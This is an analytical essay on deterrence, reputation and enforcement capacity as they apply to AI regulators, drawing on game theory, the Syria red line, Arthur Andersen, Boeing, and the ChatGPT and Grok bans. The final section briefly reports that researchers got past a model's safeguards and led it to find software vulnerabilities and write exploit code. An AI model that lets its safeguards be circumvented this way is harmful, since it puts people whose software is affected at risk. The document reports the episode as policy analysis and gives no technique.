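If all 100 firms violate, no firm has a reason to stop, but if only five do, those five are certain to be fined and no other firm has a reason to join them. The same firms, with the same fine and the same officials, can therefore settle into either general violation or general compliance. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) analysed this kind of system in *The dynamics of deterrence* and concluded that a higher chance of punishment can reduce the amount of punishment an authority inflicts, if potential offenders are sufficiently deterrable.

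If most firms were violating the law, the authority in the example would need to punish at least 21 a year to push the risk above 20%, but only until fewer than 25 were still violating. After that, being able to punish five a year would be enough to maintain compliance, and the authority would rarely need to punish even that many. This makes the first years of a new law unusually important, because keeping firms compliant takes less enforcement than bringing them back into compliance.

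Mistakes can start a shift from widespread compliance to widespread violation. If 30 normally compliant firms misread a new reporting form in the same year, each firm's risk of punishment drops to 17% and deliberate violation starts to pay. Nyborg and Telle (2003), in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, show that warnings can help here. If the authority first writes to all 30 firms and 28 correct the error, it can easily punish the remaining two. This is compatible with the finding that formal notices had no effect on the paper mills, because warnings in this model save the authority's limited capacity for the firms that ignore them. Warnings would not work if the authority could not punish those firms either.

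### Announcing an order of priority

An authority that can't carry out 21 punishments may get the same result by announcing whom it will punish first. Kleiman (2009), in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, gives an example with two people, Al and Bob. Complying costs each of them $10 and the penalty is $15, but the enforcer can punish only one of them in each round. If both violate, each has an even chance of being punished, so violating costs $7.50 on average, less than complying, and both violate. If the enforcer announces that it will punish Al when both violate, Al complies because he would otherwise be certain to pay $15. Bob would then be the only violator and certain to be punished, so he complies too.

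With 100 firms, the authority could publish a numbered list and promise to punish the first five violators on it. Firms 1 to 5 would certainly be punished if they violated, so they comply. Firm 6 can infer this and see that it would be the first violator on the list, so it complies too, and the same reasoning applies down to firm 100. The authority can still punish only five firms, but it doesn't have to punish any.

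For this to work, firm 100 has to believe that the 99 firms above it have all followed the argument. If it expects five of them to violate anyway, out of stubbornness or because they misjudged the risk, it can violate safely. An authority that chose its targets at random would deter firm 100 better in that case, since a sixth violator would still face an 83% risk. A published order is therefore useful for ending widespread violation but fragile afterwards. It also works best when the firms most likely to give in are at the top, and those are unlikely to be the worst offenders.

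The authority also has to know which firms are violating, and it has to keep to the list even when firm 80 commits a worse violation than firm 3. The law may also restrict how it chooses firms. Shimshack and Ward mention a Supreme Court ruling that requires the US Environmental Protection Agency to select plants for monitoring on neutral grounds, such as location and time since the last inspection. A list based on company size or model release date might pass a similar test, but a list of the companies an official most distrusts probably wouldn't.

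Kleiman also proposes a slower method that requires less reasoning from the firms. The authority concentrates on 20 firms, which puts their risk at 25% even if all of them violate. When they comply, it keeps watching them and moves its spare capacity to the next 20, covering all 100 after five rounds. Until then, the firms not yet covered know they are safe, and somebody has to defend the decision to leave them until later if one of them causes harm.

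Kleiman cites HOPE, a probation programme in Hawaii, and a drug crackdown in High Point, North Carolina, as evidence that authorities can run such schemes. A later randomised trial of programmes modelled on HOPE at four other American sites found no overall reduction in new arrests. In any case, no AI regulator can establish a violation as fast as a probation officer, who can test somebody for drugs and have him in jail within days.

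### Smuggled AI chips

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has to enforce the restrictions against traders in many countries. The capacity model fits this task better than it fits the supervision of developers, because many small resellers can overwhelm a small agency.

US penalties are high enough in principle to deter smuggling. The law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of an illegal shipment, and prison for wilful violations. A smuggler whose profit is 40% of the shipment's value would break even at a 20% risk of the maximum fine, and one whose profit is 10% would break even at 5%. These figures assume that the smuggler can pay. A shell company with no money can't, and its owner may live where American prosecutors can't reach him, so the real penalty could be little more than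 the loss of a shipment.

Smugglers' risk of prosecution is much harder to estimate, because nobody observes the smuggling that succeeds. Suppose prosecutors bring five cases in one year and ten in the next. If there were 100 smuggling operations in both years, the risk doubled from 5% to 10%. If operations doubled from 100 to 200, the risk stayed at 5%. If they fell from 100 to 20 because people were frightened, the risk rose from 5% to 50%. A press release about ten prosecutions is consistent with all three possibilities. The total value of the chips involved isn't a reliable measure of the risk either, since one large case can account for most of it.

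Estimates of how many chips reach China illegally would help, but analysts have to build them from indirect evidence such as odd trade statistics, online listings or interviews with traders. The premium that Chinese buyers pay over the normal price might be more informative. If smugglers feared enforcement more, they would want more money for the risk, and the premium should rise. But it would also rise if demand for chips grew, so analysts would have to compare it with the price of similar chips that China can buy legally.

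The capacity model also assumes that the enforcer can identify violators and lacks only the means to punish them all. The Bureau often can't identify chip smugglers, and a priority list would be pointless when it doesn't know their names, but a list of suppliers might work. The Bureau could announce that it would first investigate the server makers and distributors whose chips turned up in China most often. These are established companies with American customers and assets to lose, so, like the paper mills, they have good reason to watch what happens to other firms. They could respond by checking their customers more carefully.

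This might not reduce the total flow of chips into China. If demand there stays the same, closing one route increases the profit on the others, much as a penalty on one factory increased pollution at its competitors. A settlement with a large supplier would be decent evidence that suppliers have become more careful, but much weaker evidence that fewer chips are reaching China.

### A few developers with many lawyers

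The Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies, only a handful of which train the most advanced models. These few developers can overwhelm a regulator by making each case expensive, though there are too few of them to do it through numbers alone.

Suppose a regulator has 40 lawyers and investigators, and an ordinary case occupies ten of them for three years. It can run four cases at a time and finish about 1.3 a year. If the break-even risk is 20%, six violators face about 22% each and would rather comply, while seven face 19% and keep violating. Now suppose the developers contest every document request and appeal every decision, so that a case occupies 20 people for five years. The regulator then finishes two cases every five years, and even three violators each face a risk of only 13%. A developer that fights its case to the end therefore protects its rivals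 as well as itself, because it occupies 20 people who could work on the next case if it settled early. These figures are invented, and they ignore the backlog of old cases, which the regulator might still get to.

An order of priority is more practical with so few developers. The Al and Bob example roughly fits two leading developers and a regulator that can manage only one big case. The regulator could say that it will start with whichever company refuses access to its model, and even the last company in the queue would need to predict the decisions of only a few competitors. Punishment would still be well short of certain because the regulator might lose in court, but the risk would be 50% even if the regulator had only a one-in-two chance of winning.

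The main result from the paper mills is harder to apply to AI. Large developers would certainly hear about a fine, since their lawyers would read the decision the same day. But the mills measured their discharges and reported them monthly, and the employees responsible risked jail if they falsified the figures. When other mills saw a fine, the easiest response was to pollute less. An AI developer that sees a rival fined over an incident the rival itself reported could also respond by reporting less. Reported incidents would fall whether developers had fewer incidents or reported fewer of them.

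The sums are also very different. A typical mill saved some abatement costs or produced a little more paper by breaking the rules, and a $48,000 fine somewhere in the state was enough to make it reconsider. A developer that believes a few weeks' lead is worth €1 billion might take a fine on its rival as proof that the regulator is serious and still go ahead. It would be unwise to expect a reduction close to 64% from the first fine under the AI Act. Any reduction would also be hard to detect among only a handful of companies. If two of six developers stopped skipping a test the following year, the cause could be the fine or a new model that made the test easier to run.

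## What targets learn from threats that are not carried out

If punishing a target would hurt the enforcer's own country, the enforcer has little reason to do it once the target has broken the rule, because punishment can't undo the violation. An enforcer that cares only about the current case won't punish, and a target that expects this will ignore the threat.

The usual reply is that the enforcer has to think about its reputation, because others will break the rule if it lets one violator go. Game theorists found this intuitive argument hard to justify.

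### The chain-store paradox

In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) imagined a chain store that faces a possible local competitor in one town after another. A price war would cost the store more than sharing the market, but its owners might hope that one in the first town would deter competitors in the rest.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use simple payoffs that also fit a regulator facing a series of developers. If a developer complies, it gets 0 and the enforcer gets more than 1. If the developer violates the rule and the enforcer does nothing, the developer gets b and the enforcer gets 0. If the enforcer punishes the violation, the developer gets b − 1 and the enforcer gets −1. The penalty is therefore 1, and b, which lies between 0 and 1, is the developer's gain from the violation as a share of that penalty.

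Suppose ten developers decide in turn whether to break a rule, and each sees what happened to the earlier ones. After the tenth decides, there is nobody left to deter, so punishing it would lower the enforcer's payoff by 1 and achieve nothing. The enforcer therefore won't punish, and the tenth developer breaks the rule. The ninth developer can work this out. Since the tenth will break the rule whatever happens, punishing the ninth can't deter anybody, so the ninth breaks it too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier developer, so all ten break the rule unpunished.

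Selten called this a paradox because plausible behaviour differed so sharply from what game-theoretical reasoning implied. He thought explaining what people actually do would require a theory of limited rationality.

### How a small doubt can restore the threat

Kreps and Wilson kept the players rational but dropped the assumption that targets know the enforcer's payoffs. Targets assign a probability p, which may be tiny, to the enforcer being committed, meaning that it prefers punishing to giving way. A reluctant enforcer, which would lose by punishing, now has a reason to imitate a committed one.

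In the last encounter, only a committed enforcer punishes. Let b be the gain from violating, as a fraction of the penalty, and p the probability the developer assigns to the enforcer being committed. Violating is then worth b − p on average, so the developer complies if p is greater than b. If the gain is half the penalty, the developer complies only if it thinks the enforcer is more likely than not to be committed.

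With two encounters left, a reluctant enforcer has a reputation to protect. When p is low, it can't punish every time, because punishing would then reveal nothing and the next developer would violate anyway. In equilibrium, it punishes just often enough that a punishment raises the next developer's belief to b, the level at which that developer is indifferent between complying and violating. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance of punishment is then p / b. The current developer complies if p / b is greater than b, so p must be greater than b². With three encounters left, p must be greater than b³, and with n left, it must be greater than bⁿ.

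| Encounters left | Gain is half the penalty | Gain is two-thirds of the penalty | Gain is nine-tenths of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

With ten encounters left and b at 0.5, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the enforcer is committed is enough to deter violations. This result made the paper famous, but the effect weakens quickly as the gain from a violation approaches the penalty. A lead worth €1 billion to a developer that faces a €1.5 billion fine belongs in the middle column. If the gain is larger than the penalty, the enforcer's reputation doesn't matter. The model also assumes that everybody sees every violation.

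In an example from Kreps and Wilson, developers start with a 10% belief that the enforcer is committed to punishing every violation (p = 0.1), and a developer violates if the chance of punishment is below 50% (b = 0.5). In the early encounters, even a reluctant enforcer would punish, so no developer violates. With three encounters left, the overall chance of punishment has fallen to 40%, and the developer violates. A reluctant enforcer then punishes one time in three. If the enforcer punishes, the next developer's belief that it is committed rises to 25%, which leaves that developer indifferent between complying and violating. If it doesn't, the remaining developers know that it is reluctant and won't punish them.

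All of this requires the enforcer to give some weight to future encounters. Suppose each compliant developer is worth 2 to the enforcer. A reluctant enforcer that values the next encounter at less than a third of the present one will then give way at the first violation, and a small p no longer deters anybody. An official who expects to leave office before the next case might behave this way.

Targets can have reputations too. Kreps and Wilson also consider a single opponent that might be the type that gains from violating even when punished. The two sides then play a game of chicken, in which each bears losses in the hope that the other will give in first. A regulator could face a similar contest with a developer known for fighting every case to the end.

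### Untested threats and abandoned ones

In Kreps and Wilson's model, a committed enforcer always punishes, so a single failure to punish proves that the enforcer is reluctant. The target then puts zero probability on the enforcer being committed, even if it punishes the next violation. Kreps and Wilson admit that some of these beliefs are a modelling choice. But a failure to punish has to seriously damage the enforcer's reputation, because otherwise a reluctant enforcer wouldn't punish to protect it.

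If nobody breaks the rule, targets learn nothing and their belief doesn't change. An untested threat can still stop working, because deterrence requires a stronger belief when fewer encounters remain. With b at 0.5, a 2% belief is enough to deter with six encounters left, when the minimum is about 1.6%, but not with five, when the minimum is 3.1%.

Real enforcers are less consistent than the committed one in the model. Suppose developers think that a committed regulator would fine 80% of the violations it knew about and a reluctant one 10%, and that the two are equally likely. One publicly known violation that ends without a fine cuts their confidence that the regulator is committed from 50% to 18%, and a second cuts it to 5%. In the example based on the paper mills, an unpunished violation hardly mattered because even a strict regulator left most violations unpunished. A regulator loses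 the most credibility when everybody knows about the violation and nobody sees a good reason for sparing the violator.

### Leaving something to chance

An enforcer that would never choose to inflict a terrible punishment may still be willing to run a small risk of it. Schelling (1980) explains this with two people in a rowing boat, in *Threat That Leaves Something to Chance*, a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. If one threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him, but he is more persuasive if he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over.

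Schelling's weekly risk of 1% adds up to almost 10% over ten weeks and about 41% over a year, so the target has a reason to comply soon. A much larger risk would be self-defeating because the danger begins at once and the target needs time to comply. If compliance takes five days, a daily risk of 1% means about a 5% chance of disaster even if the target cooperates, and a daily risk of 20% means a 67% chance. An ordinary deterrent threat doesn't have this limit because it is carried out only if the target misbehaves.

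Schelling thought that uncertainty helps a threat when the outcome depends on events that the enforcer doesn't fully control. Government decisions are one source of such uncertainty, because several people with different values and information take part and the result may depend on who is present. Vagueness alone doesn't help. If an enforcer announces that it may or may not punish, depending on how it feels at the time, the target can guess that it will prefer not to.

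Divided enforcement can deter a target that can't tell which authority will prevail, even if the head of the regulator would privately prefer to avoid a confrontation. But the authorities also have to be able to end the risk of punishment once the target complies.

### The political price of backing down

An enforcer can also make a threat more believable by ensuring that it would lose more by backing down than by carrying the threat out. Suppose a government would lose 1 unit by punishing a target, but voters would make it lose 1.5 units for backing down after a public threat. The government then does better by punishing. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, calls the loss from backing down an audience cost. In his model of a crisis between states, this loss grows as the public confrontation continues, and the side with the stronger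 domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises since 1945 for signs that threats gain credibility because voters punish leaders who don't carry them out, and found hardly any. Leaders usually keep their threats vague enough to back out of. Voters care more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it matches an earlier speech, and their concern for national honour doesn't depend much on whether the leader made an explicit threat. Threatened authoritarian governments don't seem to treat the prospect of such punishment as a reason to believe a threat. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader merely for failing to carry out a threat.

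The political scientist Kenneth Schultz had already suggested that such cases might be rare because leaders who would be punished severely for bluffing avoid it, so the punishment is seldom observed. Snyder and Borghard reply that the theory works only if leaders take some risk of punishment, and that leaders do sometimes abandon threats in public, where researchers can observe what follows.

Survey experiments avoid this selection problem. Michael Tomz accounted for Americans' views on the policy and still found that they disapproved of a hypothetical president who made a threat and didn't follow through. Snyder and Borghard suspect that a survey makes the failure to follow through more conspicuous than news coverage would. In another experiment, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that the disapproval was much weaker when the president could point to new information.

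Voters may also have a reason to punish empty threats even if they don't care about consistency. *Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost* uses a formal model to show that citizens do best if they always punish leaders who start a crisis and then back down. Whether they should punish backing down more than going to war depends on the status quo and on the costs of war. Credibility depends on this difference in punishment, because voters who punish a leader equally for fighting and for retreating discourage careless threats but give the leader no reason to carry one out.

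Some people may feel bound by a threat they have made even when there are no voters to hold them to it. In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) ran a laboratory version of the entry game in which defenders could send threats at no cost. The threats deterred opponents in early rounds, and defenders who had sent them became more eager to fight.

An AI regulator that backs down from a threat would probably face less public backlash than a president who backs down in a military crisis. Legislators and journalists might criticise it for abandoning a shutdown, but millions of people who use the model would be relieved. On Snyder and Borghard's account, the regulator would lose public support mainly if the public had wanted the shutdown.

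### The dispute over reputation

All these arguments assume that targets look at what an enforcer did before. Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press doubted this on the basis of historical case studies. Mercer argued that when an adversary backs down, leaders attribute this to the circumstances of that crisis and so don't expect the adversary to do it again. In his theory, an adversary can earn a reputation for firmness but not for weakness. Press studied how Nazi leaders judged their opponents in the 1930s and how American officials judged the Soviet Union. He found no evidence that either group predicted an opponent's behaviour from its record of backing down. In his view, they considered whether the opponent had the power to carry out the threat and enough at stake to do so.

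Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that leaders estimate what an opponent has at stake partly from its past behaviour. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already drawn these conclusions and concentrate on new information, so a historian who reads only the records of the crisis will miss the influence of past behaviour. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister concluded from Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not respond with force. His inference was influential but wrong, as Britain did respond with force.

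Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested the idea with a dataset of 2,332 military incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and assumed that this reputation faded to nothing over ten years. Then they looked at whether other countries started new disputes with that country.

A country that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a challenge as one that hadn't yielded in ten years. Some of this difference arose because some countries get into more disputes of every kind, but the risk was still more than double after the researchers adjusted for that. When they excluded challenges from the country it had yielded to, the increase fell to about 60%, which suggests that other countries also learn from seeing a country yield, but less. The risk was no lower after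 the leader who had backed down left office.

The effect was much stronger when the new dispute was of the same kind as the old one. Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than 15 times as likely, while yielding over other issues had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges that was not statistically significant. The evidence that a good reputation deters challenges is weaker. A country with no military victory in the past ten years was 50% more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before, but this difference appeared only after adjusting for how many disputes the country had been in.

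These are correlations, and countries don't back down at random. Trouble at home might lead a government to yield to one neighbour and also prompt another to challenge it. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also compared each pair of countries with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between pairs, and the result held. That comparison can't rule out the effect of a temporary weakness that outsiders noticed but that is missing from the data.

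Governments that make concessions to separatist rebels also face more challenges afterwards, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo pointed out in War on the Rocks. A sceptic in the same publication accepted that a state's record probably influences how others see it, but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The statistics are compatible with that position, since they show that yielding tends to precede new challenges, especially over similar issues, but not that every threat must be carried out.

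### The red line over Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2012, during Syria's civil war, President Barack Obama said that moving or using "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons would cross a red line and change his calculus. He didn't say what he would do. By June 2013, his administration had concluded that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons on a small scale, and it promised more support to the opposition. On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The US government put the death toll at more than 1,400.

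The United States prepared to strike Syria. On 29 August, the British House of Commons rejected military action by 285 votes to 272. Two days later, Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would ask Congress for authorisation first. A Senate committee approved, but support in the House of Representatives looked doubtful and neither chamber held a final vote. Russia then proposed an alternative, and on 14 September it agreed with the United States on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014.

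Chemical attacks continued, with Syrian forces using chlorine, which has ordinary industrial uses, from 2014 onwards. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and the new US president, Donald Trump, ordered a strike on a Syrian air base with 59 cruise missiles. A year later, after a chlorine attack killed dozens in Douma, the United States, Britain and France struck three sites.

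Critics say Syria called Obama's bluff. His defenders answer that the agreement removed more chemical weapons than air strikes could have destroyed. Part of the disagreement comes from treating two threats as one. The 2012 threat was meant to deter Syria from using chemical weapons, and it had failed by the time of the Ghouta attack. The September 2013 threat was meant to compel Syria to act, and Syria did much of what the United States demanded, although it evidently kept or rebuilt some capacity to make sarin.

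The second threat's success is harder to explain, since the British had dropped out and Congress was reluctant. A moderate chance of air strikes may have been enough, because Syria could remove the danger by giving up its chemical weapons and keep fighting with conventional ones. Obama also maintained that he could act without Congress, so a hostile vote might not have stopped him. Russian pressure is another possible explanation, and we can only guess what President Bashar al-Assad believed at the time.

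The case gives little support to the theory of audience costs. Obama's original wording was vague, and polls found more Americans against strikes than in favour, so he had no obvious reason to fear voters' anger if he held back. Turning to Congress also let him share responsibility for the decision. This is close to what Snyder and Borghard would expect.

Some critics went further and blamed the episode for Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. The reputation statistics barely support this claim. The United States didn't clearly yield, since it obtained a major concession, and yielding over other issues was a poor predictor of territorial challenges. Russia's interests in Crimea and its military position there seem enough to explain the seizure.

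The later strikes are some evidence against the opposite view, that credibility would have solved the problem. The attack on Douma came a year after the United States had shown that it would punish chemical attacks. If Assad thought that chemical weapons would help him win back territory, he could probably accept damage to one air base. In the model, b may have been close to or above 1.

### A regulator's first cases

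A new AI regulator's threat is untested, and the European Commission's still is after its first inquiries under the AI Act. Kreps and Wilson's model predicts that an untested threat can deter developers for a while if they expect many more cases and their gain from violating is well below the penalty. It also predicts that deterrence will fade early if developers expect the legislature to repeal the law, because deterrence depends on how many cases remain before repeal.

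The first public violation puts the regulator's reputation at risk. In the model's early rounds, a reluctant enforcer punishes just as a committed one would, so a fine preserves the regulator's reputation without improving it, while letting the violator go ruins it. But a single fine at the paper mills appeared to change what other mills believed, which suggests that a fine can also improve a regulator's reputation. Whether it would do so among AI developers depends on whether they think a reluctant regulator would have imposed the same fine for show. They wouldn't learn much from a small fine in an easy case. A fine that provoked a long lawsuit or a trade dispute would be better evidence of commitment, because a reluctant regulator would have been more tempted to avoid it.

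Setting a public deadline for withdrawing a model forces a regulator to show whether it will enforce its threat, which it could otherwise have postponed. If it isn't prepared to act when the deadline passes, it would do better to hold back the threat. When it drops a case for good reasons, such as weak evidence, it should publish them, because developers may otherwise conclude that it was unwilling to punish.

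Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's findings about territory suggest that dropping a case would weaken some of a regulator's later demands more than others. If regulators resemble states in this respect, abandoning a demand to withdraw a model should make other developers more likely to resist withdrawal but have much less effect on whether they report safety incidents.

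## Threats to shut down a model, a product or a company

A shutdown can do a developer far more harm than a fine, but much of the harm falls on people who broke no rule. If a government closed a company with millions of customers, those customers would lose software that their work depends on, employees would lose their jobs and pension funds would lose their investments. The government itself would lose tax revenue and perhaps a supplier to its armed forces. Because penalties that do more damage to a developer also do more damage to the government imposing them, developers often see the harshest penalty as the least likely.

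A threat to close a company may deter even when closure is unlikely, because so much is at stake. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of a €1.5 billion fine had an expected loss of €75 million. If the developer is worth €500 billion, a 0.015% chance of closure has the same expected loss, but a board may well treat such a small chance as zero. Closing companies for minor violations would also remove any marginal deterrence, since serious violations would carry no greater penalty.

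Temporary shutdowns are easier to match to the violation. Suppose one model brings in 40% of the developer's €50 billion annual turnover. Taking it off the market for a day would cost about €55 million in sales, and a month would cost about €1.7 billion, slightly more than the largest fine the EU could impose on the company. But users lose the model immediately, even if the ban is short.

### What a shutdown leaves running

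Governments can stop a training run, withdraw a model from a market, block a service or close a company, and people call all of these shutdowns.

| Measure | Who is hurt first | How far it can be undone | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a training run | The developer and its investors | Training can resume from a saved copy, but the delay remains | Existing products |
| Withdrawing a model | Customers who rely on it | Access can return within days, though some customers may have left | Older models and downloaded copies |
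| Blocking a service in one country | Users in that country | Access can return within days | Use abroad, and use by people who get round the block |
| Closing a company | Staff, investors and customers | Hardly at all | Copies of its models, and the knowledge its staff take to competitors |

Stopping a training run is politically the easiest kind of shutdown because the public doesn't yet use the model. But if it leaves 100,000 chips idle, and each costs $2 an hour to rent, the developer loses $4.8 million a day, not counting the lead it loses over competitors. Officials can't easily see from outside what a data centre is computing, so they may learn of a dangerous training run only after it has finished. Once a model is on sale, anyone can test it, but withdrawing it (as the European Commission can request under the AI Act) will annoy far more people.

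### Arthur Andersen and Boeing

In March 2002, the US Justice Department charged Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron, a bankrupt energy company. A jury convicted the firm in June. The sentence was only a $500,000 fine and five years' probation, but a convicted firm could not audit public companies, and clients had been leaving for months. Andersen gave up that work by the end of August. It had employed about 85,000 people, most of whom had never worked on the Enron account. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had no business left to revive.

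Prosecutors then made much more use of deferred prosecution, in which they file a charge but promise to drop it after a few years if the company pays, cooperates and reforms. The number of these agreements, together with those in which prosecutors file no charge at all, rose from a handful a year to more than 30 in 2007. KPMG, another large accounting firm, got a deferred prosecution agreement in 2005 after admitting that it had sold fraudulent tax shelters, and paid $456 million. Andersen's collapse had left only four firms big enough to audit most large companies, so losing KPMG would have done more damage than losing Andersen. Closing one leading AI developer could likewise make it more damaging to close another, because the government would depend more heavily on the few that remained.

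The fear of another Andersen may have been exaggerated. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff looked for publicly traded companies that failed because of a criminal conviction between 2001 and 2010, and found none. The French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014 to breaking American sanctions and stayed in business. Andersen was unusually fragile because an auditor depends on being trusted, and lawsuits from Enron's investors might have ruined it anyway. Prosecutors also had other reasons to favor deferred prosecution, since it brought in money and promises of reform without the risk of losing a trial.

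However, if prosecutors convicted only the companies they expected to survive, Markoff's finding that those companies survived is weak evidence of how conviction would have affected the companies they spared.

The criminal case against the aircraft maker Boeing lasted nearly five years and ended without a conviction. In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the US aviation regulator over the 737 MAX, two of which had crashed, killing 346 people. They deferred the prosecution for three years, and Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Two days before the deferral ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight.

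In May 2024, the Justice Department said Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal that December. In 2025, under a new administration, the department accepted a new $1.1 billion agreement that required no guilty plea. The judge dismissed the charge that November, although he disagreed that dismissal was in the public interest.

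Boeing is one of two large makers of airliners and an important military supplier, so prosecutors' hesitation isn't surprising. But they did demand a guilty plea in 2024, and the judge's ruling and the change of administration probably affected the outcome at least as much as memories of Andersen did. Other companies watching the case would still have learned that a company accused of breaching its agreement with prosecutors may be given a second one.

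### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Authorities have been more willing to block an AI service within a single country. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. A bug had recently let some users of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante also objected that OpenAI didn't tell people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it, and didn't check whether users were children. OpenAI responded by switching off ChatGPT in Italy.

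About two weeks later, the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI explained how it trained its models on personal data, gave Europeans a form for objecting to this, let people request the deletion of false information about them, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks.

The fine took much longer and achieved less. In December 2024, the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, which the company said was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. OpenAI had made its changes long before then, and no court could restore the four weeks of service lost to the ban. A ban is therefore a more effective threat than a fine, but a mistaken ban is also harder to put right.

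The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the ban's effect on programmers' output, using hourly records from the code-sharing site GitHub for more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting round internet restrictions rose. The recovery suggests that the disruption to users from a national block fades quickly, but the pressure on the developer also fades if many of its customers find a way back in.

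In January 2025, the Garante asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek similar questions about its chatbot. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante ordered a block within days, but it had little leverage over a company willing to do without the Italian market, and DeepSeek had apparently decided that answering wasn't worth the trouble. OpenAI, by contrast, had wanted to return to Italy and could do so by changing some notices and forms.

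### The blocks on Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network X. Around the start of 2026, users were using it to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines blocked it within the week. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The Philippines and Malaysia restored access later that month, and Indonesia did so on 1 February, on condition that X kept its promises.

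It is hard to tell how much the blocks contributed. X had already limited image generation to paying users the day before Indonesia acted, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations in the same week as the new restrictions. The European Commission also opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act in January (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), but only after X's announcement. xAI's largest markets were elsewhere, so sales in the three countries probably mattered less to it than the risk that larger markets would copy the blocks.

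Reuters journalists who tested Grok after the announcement found that it still sometimes produced sexualised images of people, even when told that those people hadn't consented. If a government lifts a block because of a company's promise, it has to keep testing whether the company has kept that promise.

Both cases are slight evidence that short bans work better than fines. The bans ended within weeks, after the companies had made changes, while fines for the same conduct would have taken years. But the demands were easy to meet. OpenAI had to add forms and notices, and xAI had to disable a feature that was already embarrassing it. We can't tell from either case whether a developer would delay its next model by six months to get back into one country. The bans were also not entirely separate from fines, because the Garante had warned OpenAI that it could be fined up to €20 million or 4%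 of turnover if it ignored the order.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government imposed restrictions that took a leading American model offline worldwide. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on the afternoon of 12 June to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including US residents and its own employees. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

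The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. It adds that several weaker models could do the same. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government's letter was never published. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials were also worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

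The order got results quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Under the order, the company trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government expanded access to important new models before release, faster warnings about weaknesses and computing power for joint research, although some of this built on existing cooperation.

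OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". Its response resembles that of the paper mills that cut their pollution after a neighbour was fined, though OpenAI might have agreed to the request anyway.

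The case is evidence that a government may use a severe penalty even when much of the harm falls on its own citizens. The Commerce Department could act alone. Its under secretary for export controls told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The department could also relax the penalty gradually, and on 26 June it let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic also had reason to settle quickly. Bove points out that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would dislike the risk that the government could switch off its models at any time.

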